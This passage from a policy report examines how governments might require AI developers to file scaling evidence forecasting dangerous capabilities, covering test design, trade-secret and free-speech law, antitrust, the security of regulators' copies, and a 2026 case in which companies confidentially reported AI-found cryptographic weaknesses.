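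An AI rule could easily have the same gaps. If it required a hacking test with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a developer would have no legal reason to find out what the model could do with 100 million. Peter DeMarzo, Ilan Kremer and Andrzej Skrzypacz found in *Test Design* that sellers who choose their own tests tend to favour simple pass/fail ones, and that a higher standard can produce better information. Pass/fail results are particularly unhelpful as scaling evidence because an official can't fit a curve to them. The rule should therefore require scores, and the regulator should be able to update the list of tests without new legislation.

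The regulator also has to decide which small models developers must test, since testing all of them would be wasteful. It could base this decision on general scores, such as those for coding, which developers measure for commercial reasons anyway. If coding scores rose sharply across a series of small models, the regulator could require the developer to run the hacking tests on that series.

Developers would gain less from not testing if officials could run the tests themselves, much as the FDA can demand further studies of a drug. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) proposes giving government safety agencies access to models, including versions without safeguards, so they can run such tests. For early warning, the agencies would also need access to small models and checkpoints.

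A filing should also list the danger tests that the developer decided not to run, with its reasons. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that disclosure can be worthwhile even when developers' concerns about trade secrets are justified, because it exposes conduct by developers that goes against the public interest. Skipping a test to avoid learning the result is such conduct, and a filing that contained only results would not reveal it.

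Governments can reward testing as well as penalize failure to test. Since 1997, US law has offered drug companies six more months of protection from competition for completing FDA-requested studies in children, whatever the studies find. An AI regulator could offer a faster review to developers that file a full set of danger tests. In the worked example, any benefit worth more than 7 to the developer would make it test again, provided it received the benefit whether the result was alarming or reassuring.

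## Competition and trade secrets: what disclosure costs developers

Developers' main objection to disclosure is that it would help their competitors. How much it would help depends on whether a filing includes recipes as well as results. A result is a finding about what models can do, such as a forecast that a developer's next model will solve 39 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. A recipe is the data, training method and settings that produced it. Regulators mostly need results, and although competitors mostly want recipes, a result alone can also be valuable to them.

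### What a rival can do with a scaling result

Scaling results can show a rival which methods work, how much compute to use on each, and which lines of research to drop. Even just knowing that something works can change the rival's plans. Suppose there are 20 possible changes to a training method, each costs $2 million to test, and a change that works is worth $30 million. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them works and a 50% chance that none does. It won't search, because testing the changes one at a time until it found one that worked or ran out would cost $30.5 million on average, for an expected gain of $15 million. The table shows how more information changes its decision.

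| What the rival learns | Average cost of testing | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Does not search | 0 |
| One of the 20 works | $21 million | $9 million |
| One works, and ten others failed | $11 million | $19 million |
| Which one works | $2 million | $28 million |

The recipe is worth about three times as much to the rival as the result alone, but even the result is enough to make the rival start searching.

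Something similar may have happened in 2024. That September, OpenAI released its o1-preview model with charts showing that scores rose with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time to answer, but it kept the training method private. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model of comparable ability, the following January. DeepSeek had already been using reinforcement learning for mathematics, so it might have succeeded just as quickly without the charts.

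Secrets also spread when staff change jobs, and a company that suspects this may not win in court. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lost a suit over its former employees because it had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets. Disclosure therefore harms a developer's competitive position less if rivals would soon have learned the same thing anyway.

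### Filing the result without the recipe

A developer can leave many details out of a filing without changing the forecast. In the earlier hacking example, the official doesn't need to know the compute of each run, only the ratios between them. The developer could label its three small runs 1, 10 and 100 and the planned run 1,000. The fitted line would have the same slope, and the forecast would still be 39 per cent. The developer could also give its training methods code names, as long as it said which runs used the same method.

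These omissions would make the filing harder to check. An official who saw only ratios could not tell whether the planned run exceeded a legal threshold in FLOP, or notice that a company had left most of its compute unexplained. Inspectors could confirm on the developer's premises that the true figures matched the labels.

The separation is hard to maintain when a result is surprising. If the finished model solves 70 per cent of the exercises, the official needs to know why the forecast was so low, and the reason may be a new training method that the company wants to keep secret. The official could ask how much the method improves efficiency and whether the gain is likely to continue, and leave the details to an inspector. Even this limited disclosure would worry some developers, since Anthropic's redactions to the METR report covered forecasts as well as estimates of algorithmic progress.

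### What happened when drug companies learned of each other's failures

Drug research offers the best evidence of what companies do with their competitors' results. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed projects in phase 2 trials from 1997 to 2014. Phase 2 is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. A competitor's failure leaves a company more of the market, but it is a bad sign for the company's own drug if both rely on the same technology. Krieger compared how often companies abandoned their own projects with and without news of a competitor's failure, allowing for the usual life cycle of a project.

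| Competitor's failed project | Effect on the rate at which companies abandoned their own |
|---|---|
| Same market, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different market, same technology | Rose 18% |
| Same market, different technology | No effect on average |

Krieger roughly estimated that without this learning, companies would have run phase 2 trials for another 1,683 quarters in total, an increase of 3.7 per cent. The learning therefore moved more than $2 billion of research spending to other uses. Some of that money would probably have gone to drugs that were bound to fail, but companies may also have abandoned a few that would have worked.

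Krieger studied news of failures, whether or not a law required companies to reveal them. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation*, Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined the 2007 US law that made companies post trial results, using 24,608 yearly records of company projects from 2002 to 2012. After the law, companies were about 5 per cent more likely to suspend a project, and they started fewer new ones.

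The 2008 financial crisis could have had the same effect, so Hsu and colleagues compared diseases that the law affected to different degrees. Academic researchers had already begun disclosing more in 2004, when medical journals started to require registration, so the 2007 law added the most information about diseases where companies dominated research. Suspensions rose more in those diseases. Before the law, a company was less likely to suspend a project when its competitors suspended theirs, but it became more likely to do so once it could read the details of failed trials. Companies that were new to a disease or short of money reacted most strongly.

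Hsu and colleagues also found that, after the law, companies' spending matched their investment opportunities more closely and serious adverse events fell. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* found that complaints to the FDA about affected companies' products rose after the law, as did recalls. Both findings could be true if publication made doctors and patients quicker to report problems, or companies quicker to withdraw faulty products.

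Fewer projects may also mean fewer treatments. Hsu and colleagues estimated that if diseases with slow growth in active projects had received as much investment as those with fast growth, the burden of the slow-growth diseases would have fallen by 8.27 per cent, saving 7.6 million years of healthy life. They also linked better drug quality to an 8.76 per cent reduction in health losses in the diseases where adverse outcomes grew least. These comparisons are too rough to show whether the law improved health overall.

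Companies also build on each other's successes. Li and Papanikolaou (2025) linked drug candidates to later, chemically similar drugs and found that novel candidates inspired more successful drugs than incremental ones did. Companies undervalued this learning and were reluctant to develop novel drugs. A duty to publish AI training methods could similarly discourage original research, because competitors would capture more of its benefits.

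Imitation would probably hurt AI developers more than it hurts drug companies. A new drug usually has patents, and US law generally gives it at least five years of protection from certain competitors after approval. A training method often has no protection except secrecy, and a rival may be able to adopt it within weeks. However, the drug studies measure the effects of public information, whereas a confidential filing would neither help rivals nor save them from repeating failed experiments unless the regulator shared some of it. The regulator could share failures that mainly concern safety, such as when a method of training models to refuse hacking requests stops working in larger models.

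### When disclosure takes a company's property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection covers trade secrets. Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had filed formulas and safety data with the Environmental Protection Agency because it could not sell its products without registering them.

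The outcome depended on the law in force when Monsanto filed each set of data, as the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025) explains. From 1972 to 1978 the law guaranteed that trade secrets would stay confidential, so publishing data filed in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy for data it filed before 1972, when there was no such guarantee, or after 1978, when the law expressly let the EPA publish health, safety and environmental data. The 1978 law also came close to separating results from recipes, because it exempted manufacturing and quality control processes from publication.

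An AI law could state from the start which results the regulator may publish. If the legislature instead promised complete secrecy and later changed the rule, the government might have to compensate developers for publishing results they had already filed.

Massachusetts went further than the pesticide law by allowing officials to publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The First Circuit's *Philip Morris, Incorporated v. Reilly* (2002) blocked the Massachusetts law. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly c/w United States Tobacco Co. v. Reilly* (2002), the court thought the loss of trade secrets outweighed speculative health gains. It also held that Massachusetts had offered the companies no substantial benefit in return, and could not make them give up secrets merely to sell a legal product. The three judges split three ways, as Holland & Knight (2004) noted,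 which weakens the ruling as precedent.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was more favourable to regulators in *Stolfi*. Oregon required drug makers to report on large price increases and let officials publish trade secrets if the public interest required it. The court upheld the law, reasoning that drug makers accept the risk of publication in exchange for access to a heavily regulated market, much as Monsanto did. It added that companies can expect less secrecy for health and safety information, which governments have long required them to disclose. But the drug makers challenged the whole law before Oregon had published any of their secrets, so a company could still win a case about a particular disclosure.

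AI developers could argue that they are more like tobacco companies, since most of their models need no permit. The Supreme Court may clarify the point. SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day* (2026) lists the drug makers' petition against the Oregon ruling as pending. One question in the petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries have no reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that the justices asked for the federal government's views in June.

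Oregon's experience also shows how freely companies claim secrecy. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade secret claims in 1,112 reports, an average of more than four per report. The state had published none of the information they claimed was secret. An AI regulator would need staff to examine such claims, or developers could keep almost anything out of public view by labelling it a trade secret.

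### Public requests for confidential filings

Anyone can request evidence that a developer files with a federal agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. But when companies had been required to file information, many courts for decades let agencies withhold it only on limited grounds, such as when its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm.

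The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), after a South Dakota newspaper requested data on how much individual shops received in food stamps. The court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. It did not decide whether the promise is necessary. An AI law could remove that doubt by promising confidentiality, though under *Monsanto* the promise would also give developers a claim if the government later published their data. A 2016 amendment to the Act also requires agencies to consider whether they can foresee harm from a release.

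### xAI's challenge in California

The most direct test for AI is xAI's lawsuit over AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The summaries must cover 12 topics, including the sources of the data and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued in December 2025 and posted a brief summary the next day, while arguing that fuller compliance would reveal its trade secrets.

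Federal judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend California's AI training data law at xAI's request. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not said what was distinctive about its own. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his objection to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". xAI appealed, and its lawyers told the Ninth Circuit that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. The court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The law remains in force during the appeal.

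Hattingh (2026) points out in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that specific methods are easier to protect as trade secrets than general descriptions. A developer could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule it uses. Disclosing scaling evidence would be harder to defend as harmless, because a precise curve can be both a result and a useful guide for a competitor. Hattingh suggests that disclosure to regulators might meet some of the public interest in such information. In LawAI's view, sending information to regulators, or letting companies redact trade secrets from public versions, reduces the risk of a successful claim.

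### The free-speech objection

American companies also argue that compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts apply different tests to different kinds of speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Commercial speech, such as information about a product for sale, gets less protection, so laws that require companies to disclose such information often survive.

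Bernal treated California's training-data summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on free speech, but that was not enough to suspend the law. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a brief supporting California, argues for a relaxed test when a law provides accurate information about commercial products. Popular AI reports that appeal judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

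Filing evidence with a regulator raises a different free-speech question from publishing it. In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit favoured reserving strict scrutiny for reports that require a political or ideological statement. But it decided the case on the narrower ground that the Oregon reports were commercial speech, and the dissenting judge, Carlos Bea, called the broader discussion unnecessary to the decision. In 2024, the same court had applied strict scrutiny to a confidential reporting duty in a California law on children's online safety. Confidentiality therefore doesn't settle the free-speech question, even if it does the most to protect trade secrets.

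A duty to report scaling evidence could be harder to defend as a rule about commercial speech than the Oregon law was. The Oregon reports concerned drugs already on sale, but scaling evidence often concerns a model that does not exist yet and may never be sold. A government would have to rely more heavily on the wider argument in *Stolfi*, or show that preventing severe harm justifies the rule under a stricter test.

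Requiring numbers is probably safer than requiring opinions. Bea objected to making drug makers explain their price increases but accepted that Oregon could require figures such as prices and sales revenue. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports a similar split in November 2026, when the Ninth Circuit let California require figures on companies' own emissions but temporarily blocked reports on climate-related financial risk. The court also blocked figures on indirect emissions, so a requirement will not necessarily survive because it asks only for numbers. FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit pauses SB 261 climate risk reporting*, commenting on an earlier order, inferred that the court had stronger free-speech concerns about the narrative reports than about measured emissions. An AI law could follow this pattern by requiring test scores, compute and settings,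 and leaving officials to assess the danger themselves.

### Could filing speed up rivals?

Disclosure could also make AI more dangerous by helping competitors catch up. Suppose a leading developer is six months ahead and plans to spend four of those months on safeguards. If a published method cuts that lead to two months, the developer can no longer finish the safeguards and stay ahead. It may then release the model early, and the rival that copied the method may take even less care.

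This is a strong argument against publishing recipes. It applies much less to filing results confidentially, although thieves or careless officials could still expose them. A regulator can also reveal a result through its actions. If it suddenly warned hospitals to prepare for a new kind of automated attack, other developers might infer that someone's small models had shown the ability to carry one out, and start looking for that ability themselves. The regulator could reduce this risk by issuing warnings on a regular schedule and combining evidence from several companies.

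What developers have published suggests that some results are less sensitive than their general secrecy implies. OpenAI and Anthropic both published the loss curves described earlier, which included unreleased models. They chose what to publish, so this doesn't show that they could safely release everything. But it does suggest that a regulator should ask a developer what a competitor could do with a particular figure, instead of accepting a general claim that disclosure would speed up the race.

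Disclosure would also burden some developers more than others. If every developer had to publish its scaling results, trailing companies would learn more than the leader. Confidential filing avoids most of this transfer of knowledge, but a rule that covered only one country's developers could still impose burdens on them that their foreign competitors would not face.

### Could shared evidence help developers slow down?

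Shared evidence could also make a race less intense. Suppose two developers are level, but each cuts a month of safety testing to catch up because it believes the other is two months ahead. If they could see each other's results, both could restore the tests without falling behind. But if the evidence showed a large gap, the company behind might hurry even more.

Developers that agreed with each other to delay their models would risk breaking competition law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to limit output is one of the clearest violations. Sharing information is not automatically illegal, but courts are more suspicious when a few competitors privately exchange current, detailed data. Leading AI companies would be doing this if they shared scaling evidence with each other.

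AI developers that agree to limit competition for the sake of safety might still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on price competition among its members. The association argued that low bids would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous. AI developers could try to distinguish a narrow agreement on testing from a general agreement to slow down, but they would be taking a legal risk.

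A regulator could reduce that risk by collecting the evidence separately from each company. A developer that files because the law requires it has not made an agreement with its competitors. If the evidence justified a delay, the regulator could order one if it had the legal power, so the companies would not need a private agreement. The regulator could also warn all developers about a common danger without revealing which company's models had shown it.

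The US government could also use the Defense Production Act, which lets officials supervise voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. It used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. An AI agreement would need close supervision, because companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or exclude smaller competitors.

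## Security: leaks, dangerous details and how governments use what they learn

Confidential filing protects a developer only if the regulator keeps the evidence secret and the government doesn't use it against the company. Hackers have broken into regulators, but they also steal from AI companies, so a regulator's copy sometimes adds little risk. It is harder to prevent the government from misusing the evidence. In late 2026, AI companies told US officials in confidence that their models were getting better at breaking encryption, and the officials then reportedly asked them to pause the research.

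### Thefts from regulators

In December 2020, hackers broke into a server at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the European Union, and accessed documents on Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine. *Vaccine documents hacked at EU medicines agency* (Kemp and Hennop, 2020) quotes the companies as saying that "no systems have been breached" on their side. The hackers therefore got the material through the regulator, although the companies had kept their own copies safe.

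*Updated* (Oakes, 2021) reports that the hackers had reached only one of EMA's applications. A month later, an Italian security firm found 50 stolen files on the dark web, according to FDAnews' *Hacked Documents on COVID-19 Vaccines Were ‘Manipulated,’ EMA Says*. The leak included confidential emails about vaccine evaluation. EMA found that the hackers had altered some of them in ways that could undermine public trust.

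A thief could similarly change an AI forecast from 39 per cent to 90 and cause a panic. If the regulator had published a cryptographic fingerprint of each filing, as suggested earlier for registry entries, anyone could see that the forged version didn't match. Fingerprints would not help with forged emails between officials, which the regulator would simply have to deny.

The other breach happened at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps others prevent such attacks. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into an online system that chemical plants used to file their security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. Security Affairs quotes CISA's finding that the intruder had installed a tool for running commands remotely but had not gone beyond one device or removed any data. In a letter to those affected, CISA (2024) still warned that the intruder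 might have had access to the plans and assessments.

The agency sent that letter on 20 June, nearly five months after the breach. At the pace the AI Security Institute measured in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would double in that time. An AI law should require the regulator to tell a developer about a breach within days, so that the developer can tighten its security while the stolen forecast is still current.

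Congress let the chemical security programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, but CISA still held the files six months later. An AI regulator could limit such losses by deleting most of each filing on a fixed date. It would need to keep only the forecasts, an outline of the methods and the eventual results to judge a developer's record.

### How much risk a second copy adds

AI companies are also targets of theft. On 8 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, said that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions. The public learned of the breach only when the New York Times reported it a year later. In January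 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about Google's AI computing systems while working with Chinese technology firms.

Nobody can calculate whether companies or regulators lose more to theft, because neither publishes a full list of thefts. But we can work out when a second copy matters. Suppose each regulator has a 3 per cent chance a year of having its copy stolen, and that the thefts are independent.

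| Chance that the company loses the evidence | Total with one regulator's copy | Total with five regulators' copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 23% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |

Giving a regulator a copy of the evidence adds modestly to the risk of theft for a company with weak security, but makes theft four times as likely for a company with very good security. If several governments want the evidence, it would be safer for one to hold it and send the others its conclusions.

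The table treats every theft as equally harmful. A thief who took only results from a regulator would gain less than one who took both results and recipes from a company. But the regulator would hold filings from every leading developer in one place, which would attract more capable spies and let a single break-in expose all the filings.

### Details that could help an attacker

A filing can indicate which ability is coming and when, even if it contains no recipes. If a forecast showed that a company's next model would solve half of a set of hacking exercises, a criminal could prepare to use the model on release, and a foreign intelligence service would know which company to steal from. Neither would learn from the forecast how to carry out an attack. Biological tests are more sensitive because the questions themselves may contain hazardous information.

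The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading American developers, proposes a preliminary scheme with three levels of disclosure for biological tests. The last column below extends the scheme to scaling evidence.

| Who sees it | Biological tests | Comparable scaling evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The public | General methods, main findings, limitations | Accuracy of past forecasts, overall level of concern |
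| Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis | Small models' scores, the forecast and its range |
| Those who have to deal with the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets | Test questions, the method behind a sudden gain |

The proposal also covers how testers strengthened a model, for example with a scaffold. Many of the experts consulted wanted this information published, but not enough agreed, so the proposal puts it on the middle level. A regulator would need it in any case to interpret a hacking forecast.

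For many items, the right level of disclosure depends on the result. The brief cites some experts' view that a developer should be more open when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model crosses a danger threshold, the developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. This makes sense for security, but over time the public record would contain detailed evidence for reassuring results and almost none for alarming ones. An attacker could also learn something when a company suddenly published less than usual. To avoid this, a regulator could set the public format in advance and have developers fill in the same few fields whatever they found.

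The forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set time such as 12 months. A forecast can't be patched, but it becomes much less sensitive once the model is on sale and anyone can test it, so the release date would often be a better trigger for publication. For models that stay inside the company, the law would still need a time limit.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

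AI companies already choose between publication and confidential disclosure depending on what they find. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published the details.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to protect the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not disclose which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses or exactly when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US post-quantum standards,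 newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

Some of what the companies told the government seems to have been scaling evidence, since it was a forecast of a dangerous capability that no model yet had. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US testing body, about unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics relevant to encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months.

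Confidential disclosure helped defenders in this case. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Google and the software organisation Mozilla also sped up their plans, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward to the first half of 2027. None of these defenders had to know how the attacks worked, because the replacement encryption already existed. Hospitals preparing for a new hacking ability, or health agencies preparing for a biological one, would probably need more detail.

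The secrecy also caused confusion. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published research on a possible quantum attack against some of the newer encryption, and at first it was unclear whether the warning concerned the same work. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to explain that it did not. The centre had learned of the discovery behind the warning from the United States through classified channels. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, which independent cryptographers had no way to check, and referred questions about who had made it and why the details were secret to the NSA.

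### The reported pause

The government reportedly sought a pause in some research as well as information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to anonymous sources in a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's pause began in October and Google's in November. VandeHei was less certain that all of them had complied. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said it was working with the companies to protect against spies.

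The same sources told Reuters that the NSA was considering rules for the whole field. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would have to limit customers' ability to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the government should decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results.

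Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, objects to slowing the research but not to confidential reporting. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports withholding discoveries that threaten systems in use while defenders assess and fix those systems. But she argues that people can trust an encryption method only after many researchers have tried to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause would therefore hold back legitimate researchers without stopping an adversary from finding the same weakness. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, though her argument doesn't depend on it.

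Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which makes it more plausible that others will too. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates apply to cryptography, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead.

The case for a pause rests on the risk of theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work and use it to break encryption. A short delay could help if defenders used it to replace the weak algorithms before there was a method to steal. It would help much less if a foreign laboratory was about to find the method on its own.

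A pause can also leave officials with less evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test models' cryptographic abilities before release. If a worrying forecast leads the government to stop these tests, officials will have to judge the next model from old results. The government could instead let companies keep running a fixed set of tests, provided they report the scores in confidence and don't develop any new weakness into a working attack.

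### What a government might do with the evidence

The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. An agency that learns of a new weakness first may prefer to exploit it before letting anyone fix it. EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers, is widely attributed to the NSA, which reportedly used it for years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. The next month, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England.

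A government could also use the evidence to restrict a developer. VandeHei describes the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models as something like a "secret regulatory regime". He reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and it is not entirely clear why it keeps this heavier regulation secret. He still considers its handling of the encryption problem sensible. The government acted more openly in June 2026, when it used export controls against Anthropic's models.

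The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows another way a government can pressure a company. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

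In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite result on a parallel designation under a different law. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Washington judges accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although the congressional record points to a different view of the threats the law was meant to address. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

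The dispute was about how the military could use Claude, and there is no sign that the Pentagon drew on confidential safety evidence. But a developer could reasonably worry that it might in a future dispute, because a thorough filing would explain how the company can change a model's behaviour or block dangerous uses, and the Washington court treated that kind of influence as a risk.

Developers also have to consider which government sees the evidence first. The US government has reportedly asked for new models to go to American testers before Britain's AI Security Institute. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that this raised fears in Britain that the US government would become the only one to review advanced AI. Britain would then depend on the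 United States for warnings, as it did in the cryptography case, and would have trouble checking them. A second tester gives some protection against a government that exaggerates a danger or keeps quiet about one.

Even a small chance of retaliation could make a developer less candid. In the earlier worked example, a developer required to disclose hazards would still test for one if disclosing it cost less than $25 million. Suppose confidentiality reduces that cost to $20 million. If the developer also sees a 10 per cent chance that officials will use the filing to deny it contracts worth $100 million, the expected cost rises to $30 million and the developer stops testing.

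The cryptography case suggests that this effect has limits, because Anthropic reported its findings while in a legal fight with the same government. But a weakness in the internet's encryption is about the hardest finding to keep quiet, since the company relies on that encryption too and a rival may find the same flaw. A forecast that hacking scores will rise by 20 points is much easier to leave out or describe vaguely.

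### Safeguards compared

Several safeguards could reduce these risks, though each of them makes something else harder.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading room, where officials see documents but take no copies | Theft from the regulator | Officials can't easily redo calculations or compare companies |
| Inspection at the developer's offices | Theft from the regulator, false or selective filings | It takes more staff, and inspectors may see unrelated secrets |
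| Summaries without recipes | Help to rivals and attackers | Officials can't explain a surprising result |
| Legal limits on use | Retaliation against the developer | A later government may repeal or ignore them |
| Staff with security clearances | Leaks by officials | Many foreign experts can't take part |

A regulator could keep the summaries and leave the most sensitive material with the developer. In the hacking example, the regulator would keep the three scores, the forecast, the range and the scaffold. Inspectors would go to the developer's offices to check the scores against the original logs and find out why a model had beaten its forecast. A reading room is cheaper than an inspection but gives less protection against dishonesty, because the developer chooses what to put in it.

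Requiring security clearances would make it easier to share evidence with allied governments through classified channels, but it would also shrink an already small pool of specialists. Reuters reports that American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and one source said some cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it. An AI regulator could require clearances only for staff who handle evidence about weapons or working attacks, and let other experts assess the forecasting methods.

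Only legal limits on how officials may use filings address retaliation directly. In American aviation, for example, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator may not use those reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. An AI regulator must be able to act on what it reads, so it could not offer such broad protection. The law could still prohibit officials from using a filing in unrelated decisions about contracts or supply-chain risk, or from passing it to agencies that would use it to attack other countries' networks. Developers that lied in a filing would lose this protection.

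Such promises can fail in an emergency. During the Second World War, Congress lifted the legal protection that had kept US census answers confidential. The historians William Seltzer and Margo Anderson found that in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry living in the Washington area. Developers therefore have reason to prefer a regulator that never holds their most sensitive evidence, even if the law restricts how it can be used. It would also help if the regulator were independent of the agencies that buy AI or break codes, just as NASA is independent of the aviation regulator.

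## Laws and orders now in force: how much scaling evidence they reach

No law now in force clearly requires a developer to tell a government that its small training runs predict a dangerous capability in a model it has not yet trained. The European Union comes closest, because its voluntary code of practice calls for developers to estimate when they will reach the next level of risk. American state laws mostly apply to models that already exist. Federal officials learn of forecasts mainly when companies volunteer them or an investigator asks.

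The earlier hacking example can serve as a test case. Its developer forecast that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would solve 67 per cent of the exercises. Suppose it makes that forecast on 1 March, after reserving the computers for the run. It starts training on 1 April, lets its staff use the finished model from 1 July and releases it on 1 October. Officials who want to warn hospitals before the model exists need to hear about the forecast in March.

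### The federal duty that ended in 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 would have given officials part of this information. It directed the Commerce Department to make companies report their plans for training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or more than 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the models' weights and what they found in red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry.

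In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly. Each would have covered any training run subject to the rule that was under way or due to start within six months. The company would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions.

Under that rule, officials would probably have known about the 10²⁷ run before it began. They would not have received the forecast automatically, because the required test results concerned models that a company had already developed. But the draft let officials ask for other information about safety and reliability, so they could have asked what the company expected the model to be able to do. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the department never finished the rule, and no federal reporting duty has replaced it.

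### What the EU's AI Act requires before training ends

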